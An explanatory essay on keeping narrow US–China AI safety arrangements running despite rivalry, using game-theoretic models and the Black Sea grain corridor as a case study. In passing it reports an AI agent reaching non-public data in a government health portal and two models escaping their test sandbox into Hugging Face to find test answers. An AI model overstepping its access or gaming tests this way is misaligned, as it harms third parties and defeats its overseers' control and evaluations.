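# Insulating Narrow AI Safety Cooperation from Great Power Hostility

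## What it means to insulate a narrow safety deal from a wider conflict

Governments and researchers have proposed that rival powers, above all the United States and China, warn each other when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails dangerously, and perhaps check each other's systems before they fail. It is unclear whether two states that sanction, spy on or fight each other could keep such an arrangement running. There is some precedent outside AI. Russia let ships carry grain out of Ukrainian ports for about a year during its war on Ukraine, and Washington and Moscow kept a hotline through much of the Cold War. There is almost no precedent within AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents only in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

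A narrow deal is an agreement between hostile states on one practical task that leaves their wider dispute unsettled. Insulation is whatever keeps the deal running when relations worsen elsewhere. It includes design features and habits, such as officials answering the other side's calls when they could ignore them. Linkage means making conduct on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. Spillover is damage to the deal from a dispute outside its scope, whether or not anyone intended it.

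Suppose two neighbours who share a wall are suing each other over a fence. Their narrow deal is that whoever smells gas will phone the other at once. They insulate the deal by keeping a separate number for these calls and leaving their lawyers out of it. If one of them refuses to phone until the other drops the lawsuit, that is linkage. If a lawyer tells her client never to speak to the other side, and the calls stop although nobody wanted them to, the lawsuit has spilled over.

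The AI talks offer examples of insulation, linkage and spillover. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported a case of insulation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026 and left American limits on selling advanced chips to China out of the proposal. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise against a form of linkage in which China would get better chips in return for restraint on its freely downloadable models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, worries about spillover. Over the summer of 2026, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry denounced the idea. A Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Claude, the model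 of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba barred its staff from using it. None of these moves was aimed at the planned AI talks, but Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, feared that the cycle would undermine them.

An older word for insulation is compartmentalizing. Patrick and Bennett argued for it in *Learning to Compartmentalize* in 2014, just after the G7 countries expelled Russia from their group for annexing Crimea. They noted that American and Russian officials were still working together to remove Syria's chemical weapons, negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme and cut their own arsenals. This was a real example of compartmentalizing, but an early one, since the annexation was only a few months old.

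### Why rivals might want a deal, and why they might not

States have cooperated with enemies on dangerous technology before, mostly for reasons other than goodwill. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists several motives. Some risks cross borders, so no government can manage them alone. Sometimes the leader in a technology gains by sharing part of it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Rivals may also want to make each other's behaviour easier to predict, which the Open Skies Treaty did by letting its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

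AI failures already cross borders. In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which belonged to the American company OpenAI, was working on a health research task when it reached data that was not public, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose the breach, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported. Australia had little reason to suspect an attack because it is a close American ally, but a Chinese ministry that found an American agent among its records would have had many reasons to suspect one.

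Xiao's case for talking rests largely on the possibility that a government might retaliate for an accident. An erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look deliberate to the other side, and a government under pressure may have little time or information to tell a malfunction from an attack. Xiao's own institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy, has given the same warning about AI-enabled cyber incidents. Neither account includes a case of such a misreading between the two powers, so the danger remains a forecast, though a plausible one.

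In July 2026, a month after the Medicare breach, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the tests they were taking. Commentators have used the incident to argue for cooperation. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The company then used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Sherman concludes that treating AI as a contest in which one country's gain is always the other's loss can hurt American security. That seems fair, but the episode is weaker evidence about cooperation between governments, because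 anyone could download GLM 5.2 and Hugging Face needed nothing from Beijing to use it.

The reasons for holding back are just as concrete. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may make AI systems more capable in general, including in harmful ways.
- It may help the rival more than it helps oneself.
- It may expose secrets about other sensitive matters, such as the weak points of a country's power grid or networks.
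- It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, for example by planting a backdoor in a tool that both sides use.

Relative advantage is the hardest of these to design away. Brundage and Werner (2025) observe in *America First Meets Safety First* that American and Chinese interests align at the extremes, since both countries want humanity to survive, but conflict in between, over who gains more power. The same technology has civilian and military uses, and the same event can make everyone safer while changing who is ahead. Even a warning can do both. When OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, it also revealed that it had an unreleased model "even more capable" than its newest product. A government might hesitate to give a rival that kind of information.

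The two governments also distrust each other. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. China rejected the charge as groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent announced that he had proposed the alert system. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, asked analysts about the proposal, and two of them disagreed about whether it required trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said that substance would come only once the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought an alert system could work without it, because each side need only admit that both are vulnerable. Whether trust is necessary probably depends on what the two sides are trying to do together.

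### The ladder of AI arrangements

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its operator's control. Both OpenAI cases fit that description. Legal definitions can be much narrower. The Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, according to *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Two governments could therefore sign an alert agreement and still disagree about which events to report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on a common definition, and that any reporting standard specify how serious an incident must be to require a report and who should learn what about it.

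Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up an AI model and determine how it responds to users. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. For that reason, OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models, while most Chinese developers publish theirs. Any arrangement that brings a rival's staff near secret weights requires a much larger concession than one that doesn't involve the weights.

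The most basic form of cooperation is an incident alert, in which one government tells the other, over an agreed line and in an agreed format, that a defined kind of event has happened. The sender chooses the wording and does not share model weights or test results. Xiao would start with an even smaller step, naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

The exchange of testing methods comes next. Each side explains how it examines models before release. One common method is red teaming, in which specialists deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails. The exchange requires experts to meet repeatedly, and it can involve secrets. For example, a good test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge of how to build one, and Bucknall and colleagues list such tests among the sensitive cases.

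Joint inspection is the most intrusive form of cooperation. Teams that include both rivals, or each rival's own staff at the other's sites, check a model or the computers that run it. Inspectors in a data centre could learn in detail what hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable and how the owners protect it. Joint research on verification, the technical means of confirming a claim about an AI system, is a much smaller step than letting in the other side's inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues rate this research as one of the easier fields for rivals to share. They rate joint testing of models as harder, and their working example of it comes from the United States and Britain, which are allies.

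In November 2026 Bessent said that the two governments had agreed on an alert channel and that he expected them to exchange testing practices, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are the two least intrusive steps, but the least intrusive steps are not necessarily the easiest politically, and some people would take them in a different order. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin by sharing testing methods without asking for any concession in return. They consider a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for now, but they would welcome a promise to get in touch when something urgent happens.

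### Rivalry, crisis and war

Hostility between states comes in degrees, and a deal that copes with one degree may fail at the next.

In a rivalry, states compete, spy and impose sanctions, but ordinary diplomacy works and neither government expects to fight the other soon. The United States and China were at this level in 2026. The accusations about copied models came between their presidents' meetings in May and September, and the governments planned two more meetings before the end of the year.

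A crisis begins when an event makes fighting possible within days or weeks, and leaders have to decide quickly with poor information. In 1999, American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok recall that American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and could not.

War means open fighting between the two states' armed forces. Hacking a rival's networks or arming its enemy is not war by this definition, though either can bring on a crisis.

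Much of the encouraging evidence comes from the mildest level of conflict. American and Russian officials cooperated on Syria's chemical weapons in 2014 while their governments were bitterly at odds over Crimea but not shooting at each other. An AI alert would matter most in a crisis, when misreading an accident could do the most harm and officials have the strongest reasons not to answer a call. An AI accident could even start the crisis, and the channel would then have to work from the first hour.

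### What counts as survival

A narrow deal has survived if both sides still carry out its task after their relations have worsened. A signed deal that nobody uses has not survived. If a deal has run only while relations were good, its ability to survive is untested. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thought both countries could easily set up an alert system and doubted only whether they would use it well.

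Joint inspection is easy to judge because inspectors are either admitted or refused. An exchange of testing methods survives if specialists keep meeting and sharing useful work. Alerts are harder to judge because serious incidents may be rare, and silence can mean either that nothing has happened or that someone is hiding an incident. One useful sign is whether each side answers routine test messages, even when relations are bad. Another is whether a notice was sent, and how late, when an incident becomes public by some other route. Australia, for example, could count the weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's disclosure. If Beijing learned from a newspaper about an American incident covered by the deal, the deal would have failed even if the phone line worked well.

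Deals can also shrink without ending. Inspections may slow down, or notices may contain less and less information. Such a deal has partly survived, and the useful measure is how much of its original task still gets done.

### Where the comparison with grain and missiles breaks down

Most of the evidence on narrow deals concerns objects that people can see and count. Inspectors can open a ship's hold to check whether it contains grain, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the parties agreed on camera resolution in advance, and the country to be overflown could inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

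Unlike a physical object, a model can be stolen without anything going missing, because a thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place. Anyone who holds a copy can also change it. This is routine with published models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a 2024 report in which the Biden administration noted that users can download such models and modify them without the developer's knowledge. An inspector who approves a model one day cannot tell from that visit what the same computers will be running the next.

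Advanced chips are easier to monitor than AI models because they sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power. Brundage and Werner expect that the United States and China would check each other's promises mainly by tracking the use of computing power, and they point to the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War project in which Americans and Soviets worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. However, counting chips shows how much computing a rival could do, but not what it is using the chips for. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described the methods for checking how chips are used as nascent.

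The difference matters least for incident alerts, because sending a warning doesn't require counting anything. The history of hotlines therefore applies fairly well, except that the receiver is even less likely to discover an accident that the sender conceals. The difference matters a great deal for joint inspection. Past inspections of grain ships and missile sites can show how inspectors from hostile states manage to work together, but they are a poor guide to how much those inspectors would find inside a data centre.

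## Why enemies keep a limited bargain, and when a wider quarrel breaks it

No court can make two hostile governments honour an agreement, so each keeps its side only while it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Game theorists model this as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. The model leaves out most of diplomacy, but it can help estimate how much hostility over other issues would make a narrow deal fail.

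### The price of cheating

Suppose two rivals have agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, and one of them has an accident that it could hide. Hiding it would bring a one-time gain, g, by avoiding embarrassment and keeping the rival from learning about an unreleased model. The rival then finds out and permanently stops sending warnings, so the side that hid the accident loses l, the value of a year's warnings, in every later year.

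Governments care less about a loss next year than about a loss today. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. If d is 0.9, a loss of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes next year, 0.81 the year after, and so on. The future losses add up to l × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals l·d/(1 − d). The deal therefore holds if

l·d/(1 − d) ≥ g

If d = 0.9, l = 1 and g = 3, a side that cheats gains 3 now but loses 9 later, so both sides have good reason to stay honest.

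In game theory, a grim trigger is a rule that one offence ends cooperation for ever. Real governments are more forgiving, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, uses this rule for convenience and notes that his results do not depend on it. In his model, a deal is easier to enforce when governments care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from cheating and suffer more without the deal. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break it.

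Slow detection is a particular worry for AI, where accidents are easy to hide. Suppose a state gains 3 a year by cheating until its rival notices, and the rival takes two years to notice instead of one. After discounting, the cheat gains 3 this year and 2.7 next year, and its losses start a year later and add up to 8.1. The deal still holds, but the advantage of honesty over cheating has fallen from 6 to 2.4.

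### Adding an outside quarrel

So far only cheating can end the deal. Now suppose that each year, a dispute over something else, such as sanctions or Taiwan, has a chance q of ending the deal even if both sides have kept to it. A government that cheats then gives up less, because it might have lost the benefits anyway. Next year's warnings are worth d to it only if the deal survives, which happens with probability 1 − q, so d(1 − q) replaces d in the formula.

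| Yearly chance of a deal-ending quarrel (q) | d(1 − q) | Future loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 4.26 | 3 | Yes |
| about 0.167 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3 | Only just |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 3 | No |

A one in ten yearly risk that a wider quarrel will end the deal reduces the loss from cheating by more than half, and the deal fails once the risk passes about one in six. It can fail before any quarrel happens, because a government that expects the deal to collapse soon has less reason to honour it now, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason too. Insulation works by lowering this risk, and it helps only if both governments believe the risk is low.

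Nobody can measure q, g or l for a real deal, so the exact limit means little. The model also holds the value of the deal constant, so it may underestimate how well a deal on incident alerts would hold, since alerts matter most when fighting is close. If a crisis raised l from 1 to 1.8, the deal would hold even at q = 0.3. But a crisis may also raise g, because a government under threat has more reason to hide that one of its systems has failed.

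### Borrowing strength from another issue

Linking two deals can save one that would fail by itself. The same two rivals might want to inspect each other's AI models, where cheating is very tempting (g = 12, l = 1). At d = 0.9 and with no outside quarrels, the future loss from cheating is 9, which is less than the gain of 12, so the inspection deal fails. The rivals also have a trade deal with g = 1 and l = 1, which holds easily. If they announce that cheating on either deal will end both, a government that cheats on both at once gains 13 but loses 2 a year, for a future loss of 18, so both deals hold.

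McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, shows formally that linking several repeated games can make cooperation rational in a game where it otherwise would not be. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, explains that a surplus of credibility in one place makes up for a deficit in another. In the example, trade's surplus of 8 can cover inspection's deficit of 3. Lohmann extends the idea to links between foreign and domestic politics, so that a government that breaks its word abroad also loses cooperation at home. She also identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep the two separate.

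The invented numbers suggest one reason to delink the trade deal from inspections. Linking them helps sustain inspections but makes the trade deal more fragile. Alone, the trade deal would survive a yearly risk of outside quarrels as high as 44 percent. Once it is tied to inspections, a yearly risk of just under 4 percent is enough to bring down both.

Linkage also stops working when relations are at their worst. Suppose the rivals are already in a trade war and have cancelled the trade deal. A government that cheats on inspections can now lose only the inspection deal, so the comparison is back to 9 against 12. The threat to stop trade deters cheating only if trade would continue when a government doesn't cheat. One side could offer to restore trade as a reward for honest inspections, but then the safety deal would have to wait for the trade negotiators. In 2026 the United States and China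 still had a great deal to withdraw from each other, so linkage could still deter cheating, though in a war it would have almost no effect.

Whether governments can keep two issues apart depends partly on how the issues affect each other. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) explain when states join issues in terms of spillovers, the effects that cooperation on one issue has on a state's aims on another. Spillovers can help or hinder those aims, and neither kind requires an outside dispute. Exchanging methods for testing AI models could have a harmful spillover if it helped Chinese companies build better models while Washington was restricting chips to slow them down. American officials responsible for chips would then have a reasonable objection to treating the exchange as a separate matter. They would have less reason to object to a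 bare warning that an accident had happened.

### Linkage as policy: Nixon, Kissinger and SALT II

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage an explicit policy towards the Soviet Union in 1969. They wanted progress on arms control and trade to depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and on Soviet restraint elsewhere. The results on Vietnam were poor. Arms talks opened that November while Moscow was still supplying North Vietnam. In May 1972 the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours, which gave the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, an obvious reason to apply linkage himself. He still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the first strategic arms agreements.

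Linkage worked better on an ally that depended on American goodwill. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, describes how Nixon and Kissinger got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Washington had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles posed a similar threat to American manufacturers, but Nixon and Kissinger refused to link trade to security there. Musgrave explains the contrast by the president's power to decide which issues go into a negotiation. He concludes that this power may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. His cases involve friendly governments, but the same problem arises with hostile ones, where resisting linkage is probably harder because few legislators want to defend a favour to an enemy.

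SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, shows how tying arms control to other disputes can help sink an agreement. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, though he still maintained that it served American security. The Senate never approved it, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. The treaty had been in trouble in the Senate before the invasion, so Afghanistan was not the only cause of its failure.

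In the model's terms, Carter withdrew something valuable to both countries to punish conduct on another issue, and the punishment did not change that conduct. China used the same method in 2022, when it suspended several channels with Washington over Taiwan. Both governments still largely observed SALT II's main limits for several years without ratifying it, until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. The formal treaty was easy to use as leverage because it needed a vote, but the two sides could observe its limits informally without one, and each could count the other's launchers from space.

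### Why a long future can delay agreement

When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes a deal easier to enforce. Fearon argues that a long future also makes a deal harder to reach. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and there are nearly always several possible deals that both prefer to none. If the terms will last for decades, each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

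Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. One side prefers deal x, the other prefers deal y, and the distance x − y measures what is at stake between them. Waiting costs them c₁ and c₂ per year. They discount the future at a rate r, where a low r means that they care a great deal about it. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is

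(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x − y = 1, both waiting costs are 5 and r is 10 percent a year, which gives an average wait of one year. If r falls to 5 percent, the average wait doubles to two years.

This result depends on there being only two possible deals. When negotiators can make any offer they like and know each other's preferences, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's preferences, long delays can return. Trade talks give Fearon some support. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The negotiators' own earlier deadlines had little effect.

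For AI, the argument suggests a trade-off between reaching a deal easily and keeping it. If Washington and Beijing both expect AI to matter for decades, they have reason to haggle for a long time over whose models inspectors see first. A short-term deal would be easier to reach, because less would depend on its terms, but it would also be easier to break. The same may be true of a deal that both sides expect an outside quarrel to destroy, because neither is counting on it.

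Fearon also identifies a bias in the historical record. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable tend not to negotiate seriously, or they settle for vague language. The deals historians can study are therefore mostly ones whose members thought they could manage cheating. Even if past narrow deals had a good survival rate, an AI inspection deal might not do as well, because it would be much harder to monitor.

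### What enemies have kept up in wartime

War tests these ideas most severely, and states at war have often kept trading with each other. Grinberg (2025), in *Trade in War*, examines governments' rules on trade with the enemy, product by product, in the Crimean War, both world wars and American conflicts since the Cold War. For the first six months of the First World War, Britain let its merchants export hemp, flax and tallow to Germany and licensed imports of German dyes and needles in return. India kept exporting steel and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war, but the two countries cut off trade at once when they fought over Kargil in 1999.

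In Grinberg's explanation, a government estimates how long the enemy would need to turn a product into military strength, and how much its own economy would suffer if the trade stopped. It allows the trade if it expects the war to end before the enemy could benefit militarily, or if stopping would do lasting economic damage. The government can badly misjudge how long the war will last. Germany approved dye exports to Britain in 1917, according to MIT's *Why countries trade with each other while fighting*, because its planners expected submarine warfare to bring victory within months.

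These cases differ from the repeated game. Grinberg explains the rules that each government sets for itself, and a government that profits from selling coal doesn't need the threat of retaliation to keep selling it. In the notation above, g is zero or less. The same could be true of an AI alert if the sender's main motive was to stop its rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. The sender would then warn even an enemy that had stopped sending its own alerts.

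Grinberg's test of conversion time is less encouraging. Dyes take months to become useful to an army, but a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a computer system could help an attacker the same day. Her theory also covers only states that were trading before the war, and she thinks it implausible that enemies would start trading once the fighting began. If the same is true of alerts, rivals need to have the channel working before a crisis.

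Enemies have also held back from using certain weapons. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* compares three limits that states tried to maintain in the Second World War, on submarine attacks against civilian ships, on bombing civilian targets and on chemical weapons. Because the same enemies faced one another in all three cases, hostility alone cannot explain why the limits on submarines and bombing collapsed while Britain and Germany never used gas against each other's forces. Legro looks for the explanation within the armed forces. According to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of anonymous student notes on his 1994 article, a military that already wanted to fight in a particular way would use accidents as a reason to do so. The notes are a weak source, but the argument identifies a real gap in the model, which treats each state as a single player.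 An alert about an AI accident could reach an agency whose officers would rather treat the accident as an attack.

Enemies also talk while they are at war, though not on most days. Min (2025), in *Words of War*, used more than 350 sources to record, day by day, when the two sides negotiated in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They were negotiating on 17 percent of the days. About a quarter of the 189 separate periods of talks ended the war. Talks that the enemies sought themselves ended it 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for talks that came about mainly through outside pressure.

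Min counts only negotiations about ending the fighting. He leaves out the talks in early 1953 that arranged an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners in Korea, which is the kind of narrow deal at issue here. His figures are therefore little help in judging how often limited cooperation survives a war. They are more useful for understanding why enemies avoid contact. Governments fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness. *Words of War* recounts that when Fidel Castro privately proposed negotiations to Lyndon Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not take the offer as a sign of weakness. An alert channel that both sides use routinely might avoid this problem, because a call would not be a special request.

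Governments also have good reason to suspect the other side's motives. In April 1849 the Roman Republic, a revolutionary government that had driven out the pope, defeated a French force that tried to take Rome. Louis Napoleon, the French president, sent a diplomat to negotiate and on the same day promised his general reinforcements. The diplomat, who didn't know about the promise, arranged a two-week truce, during which the Romans let French troops occupy hills overlooking the city. The general then rejected the treaty the diplomat had signed, and by June he was besieging Rome with a much larger army. Min concedes that France would probably have won anyway, but the talks made its victory easier.

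The Roman case fits a wider pattern in Min's data. He compared the sixty days before and after each failed negotiation and found that the fighting tended to shift in favour of the country that was originally attacked. In his view, the pause gave that country time to mobilise. The effect was strongest after the first failed talks of a war and did not appear around randomly chosen dates. An earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020), found that negotiations have been more frequent since 1945 but much less likely to signal the end of a war, and attributed the change to growing international pressure for peace. Leaders have learned to be wary of such talks. *Words of War* reports that Ukraine rejected a Russian call for talks in October 2022 because it expected Moscow to use the time to conscript and resupply, and that Russian sources later confirmed this had been the plan.

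A country that is behind in AI could use negotiations in the same way. It could propose that both sides pause their most advanced work while experts settle the details of inspection, then use the pause to catch up. A channel for incident alerts is much harder to exploit this way, because neither side has to stop building anything while it is open.

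## The Black Sea grain corridor, 2022–2023, from signing to collapse

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, merchant ships stopped sailing to and from Ukraine's Black Sea ports. About 20 million tons of grain sat in Odesa, and in March world food prices reached a record. On 22 July the two countries, still at war, agreed to let ships carry food out under the Black Sea Grain Initiative. It lasted 360 days, during which ships made 1,003 voyages from Ukraine and carried 32.8 million tons of food to 45 countries.

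Grinberg doubts that enemies would start trading once a war has begun. The corridor does not contradict her, because Ukraine sold the grain to other countries. But it means enemies can set up a new narrow deal five months into a war if outsiders help. Turkey, which controls the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, hosted the talks, and the UN supported them.

### Matching texts and a second agreement

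Russia and Ukraine each signed the grain deal separately with Turkey and the UN, not with each other, according to Euromaidan Press' *Agreement to export Ukrainian grain, unblock ports signed in Istanbul* (2022). Neither government had to put its name next to the enemy's, which probably made the deal easier to defend at home. The separation was mostly formal, though. Turkey, Russia and Ukraine are all parties to the shared text, the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, and make the same promises in it.

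The deal covered the ports of Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi (Yuzhny in Russian). Ships could carry only grain, related foods and fertiliser, including ammonia. The parties promised not to attack participating merchant ships or port facilities. Ukraine kept authority over all activity in its waters.

Russian missiles struck the port of Odesa less than a day after the signing. Russian officials first told Turkey they had nothing to do with it. The next day Russia's defence ministry confirmed the strike and said it had destroyed a warship and a store of anti-ship missiles. The promise not to attack covered only facilities engaged in the grain deal, so Russia could argue that the strike had not broken it. Ukraine stayed in the deal, and the first ship, the Razoni, left Odesa on 1 August.

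The UN signed the agreement as a witness, not a party. It ran the secretariat but could not overrule anyone, and the last clause of the text protected it from liability. UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* explains that the UN did not demand more inspections because the work ran on consensus, so all the parties had to agree on the pace.

The deal had an initial term of 120 days and would then renew automatically for the same period unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change it. The text set no minimum notice period, so a government could wait until the last day to give notice.

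On the same day, Russia and the UN signed a second agreement, covering Russia's own exports. In principle, Western sanctions did not apply to food and fertiliser, but many banks, insurers and shipping companies avoided Russian cargoes. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Russian Federation and the Secretariat*, UN officials agreed to "continue efforts" to clear these obstacles, and Russia agreed to facilitate food exports from Ukrainian ports. The memorandum was to last three years. It was not a treaty and created no legal obligations.

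This linkage probably helped to bring Russia in, but it was badly designed. Russia could leave the corridor at the end of any term and still have the memorandum, which ran until 2025. The UN had also offered something it did not control, since Washington, Brussels and London decide on sanctions, and private banks decide whether a Russian customer is worth the risk. If they did not cooperate, Russia would have a complaint against the UN and could most easily respond by holding up the ships leaving Ukraine.

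### One ship's voyage

The cargo ship Elefsis reached Ukraine through the corridor on 29 October 2022, and five days later it was on its way from Chornomorsk to Spain with 64,300 tons of wheat (United Nations, 2022).

Before a ship could make such a trip, Ukraine's port authority had to apply to the Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul. The centre occupied part of a Turkish military university, and a Turkish admiral headed it. Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN each had about five people there. The Russians and Ukrainians worked separately and were to meet only in an emergency. Every delegation saw the list of applications, and all the parties had to approve a ship before it could take part.

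The ship then stopped in Turkish waters for its first inspection. A joint team from all four delegations went aboard to look for unauthorized cargo and people, such as weapons bound for Ukraine. The inspectors did not check whether the ship was seaworthy or insured, and the centre charged no fee, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The narrow scope of the inspections limited what hostile inspectors could learn or legitimately dispute.

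Ships then crossed the Black Sea. From late August 2022 their route was 320 nautical miles long, as the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, announced in *The Joint Coordination Centre announces new shipping route* (2022). Warships, military aircraft and drones had to stay at least 10 nautical miles from a ship in the corridor. The centre followed each ship by satellite and by the position signals that merchant ships broadcast. These signals were unreliable. By June 2023 the centre had temporarily lost them on more than 400 voyages, and had contacted the captain each time, according to the United Nations (2023). A lost signal did not prove that a ship had done anything wrong, but in a war zone it could easily arouse suspicion.

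After loading, the ship sailed back down the corridor to Turkish waters, where a joint team inspected it again before it went on to its customer. Each delegation could therefore delay a ship at registration and at either inspection.

The Elefsis arrived on the day Russia suspended its part in the deal and sailed on the day Russian inspectors returned to work.

### What the monthly figures reveal

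Ship Technology (2023) compiled the UN's early inspection figures, and the United Nations' *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023) extends them to 14 July 2023, three days before the corridor collapsed. The average cargo is the tonnage divided by the number of departures.

| Month | Inspections per day | Ships leaving Ukraine | Exports (million tons) | Average cargo (tons) |
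|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 63 | 1.57 | 25,000 |
| September | 10.4 | 178 | 3.91 | 22,000 |
| October | 10.7 | 180 | 4.24 | 24,000 |
| November | 7.3 | 85 | 2.61 | 31,000 |
| December | 6.5 | 106 | 3.74 | 35,000 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 78 | 3.02 | 39,000 |
| February | 5.3 | 83 | 3.39 | 41,000 |
| March | 5.6 | 88 | 3.93 | 45,000 |
| April | 4.0 | 64 | 2.79 | 44,000 |
| May | 3.1 | 33 | 1.33 | 40,000 |
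| June | 2.0 | 38 | 2.02 | 53,000 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.25 | 36,000 |

Between October and March the rate of inspections fell by almost half, but exports fell by only 7 percent because the average cargo nearly doubled. Shippers most likely switched to bigger ships because every ship needed two inspections and inspections were scarce. Larger cargoes made up for most of the lost inspections for about five months, but they could not help in the spring, when many ships did not reach the inspection stage.

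The average inspection also took longer, rising from 2 hours 12 minutes in February to 4 hours 12 minutes in July. Even at that speed, one team could inspect two ships in a working day, but all the teams together completed only 11 inspections in the first half of July, none of them of ships heading for Ukraine. By then the main obstacle was getting a ship approved in the first place.

Because the UN published these numbers, outsiders could see the corridor slowing down without relying on either side's word. But they could not tell from the numbers who was responsible, and publishing them gave nobody the power to speed the corridor up.

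### The walkout of October 2022

On 29 October 2022, drones attacked Russian naval ships at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, and Russia blamed Ukraine. The United Nations (2022) reported the same day that Russia's delegation in Istanbul had told the UN coordinator it was worried about the safety of merchant ships. The delegations failed to agree on any sailings for 30 October. Russia then suspended its part in the deal indefinitely, with 97 loaded ships waiting for inspection around Istanbul.

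According to the United Nations, the Russians offered to keep talking to the UN and Turkish delegations and to cooperate remotely on urgent decisions. The other three delegations agreed to carry on. They planned to use ten teams of UN and Turkish inspectors, and they told the Russians which ships would sail and when.

The United Nations (2022) reported that those teams completed 46 inspections on 31 October and that 14 ships passed through the corridor. The October average with Russia taking part had been 10.7 inspections a day. The comparison is slightly unfair because the teams were working through a backlog and inspected only outbound ships. Still, a fourfold difference suggests that the normal pace depended more on what the parties would agree to than on how long it takes to search a ship.

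The UN Security Council met the same day at Russia's request. UN News' *Security Council debates Russia's decision to suspend participation in crucial Ukraine grain* (2022) summarizes the debate. Russia had suggested that a cargo ship in the corridor might have been involved in the attack. Martin Griffiths, the UN's emergency relief chief, replied that no ships had been in the corridor that night, and that the corridor was "just lines on a chart" and gave no one cover. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, insisted that the others could not carry out the deal without Russia, and warned that Russia would take its own measures to control ships it had not inspected.

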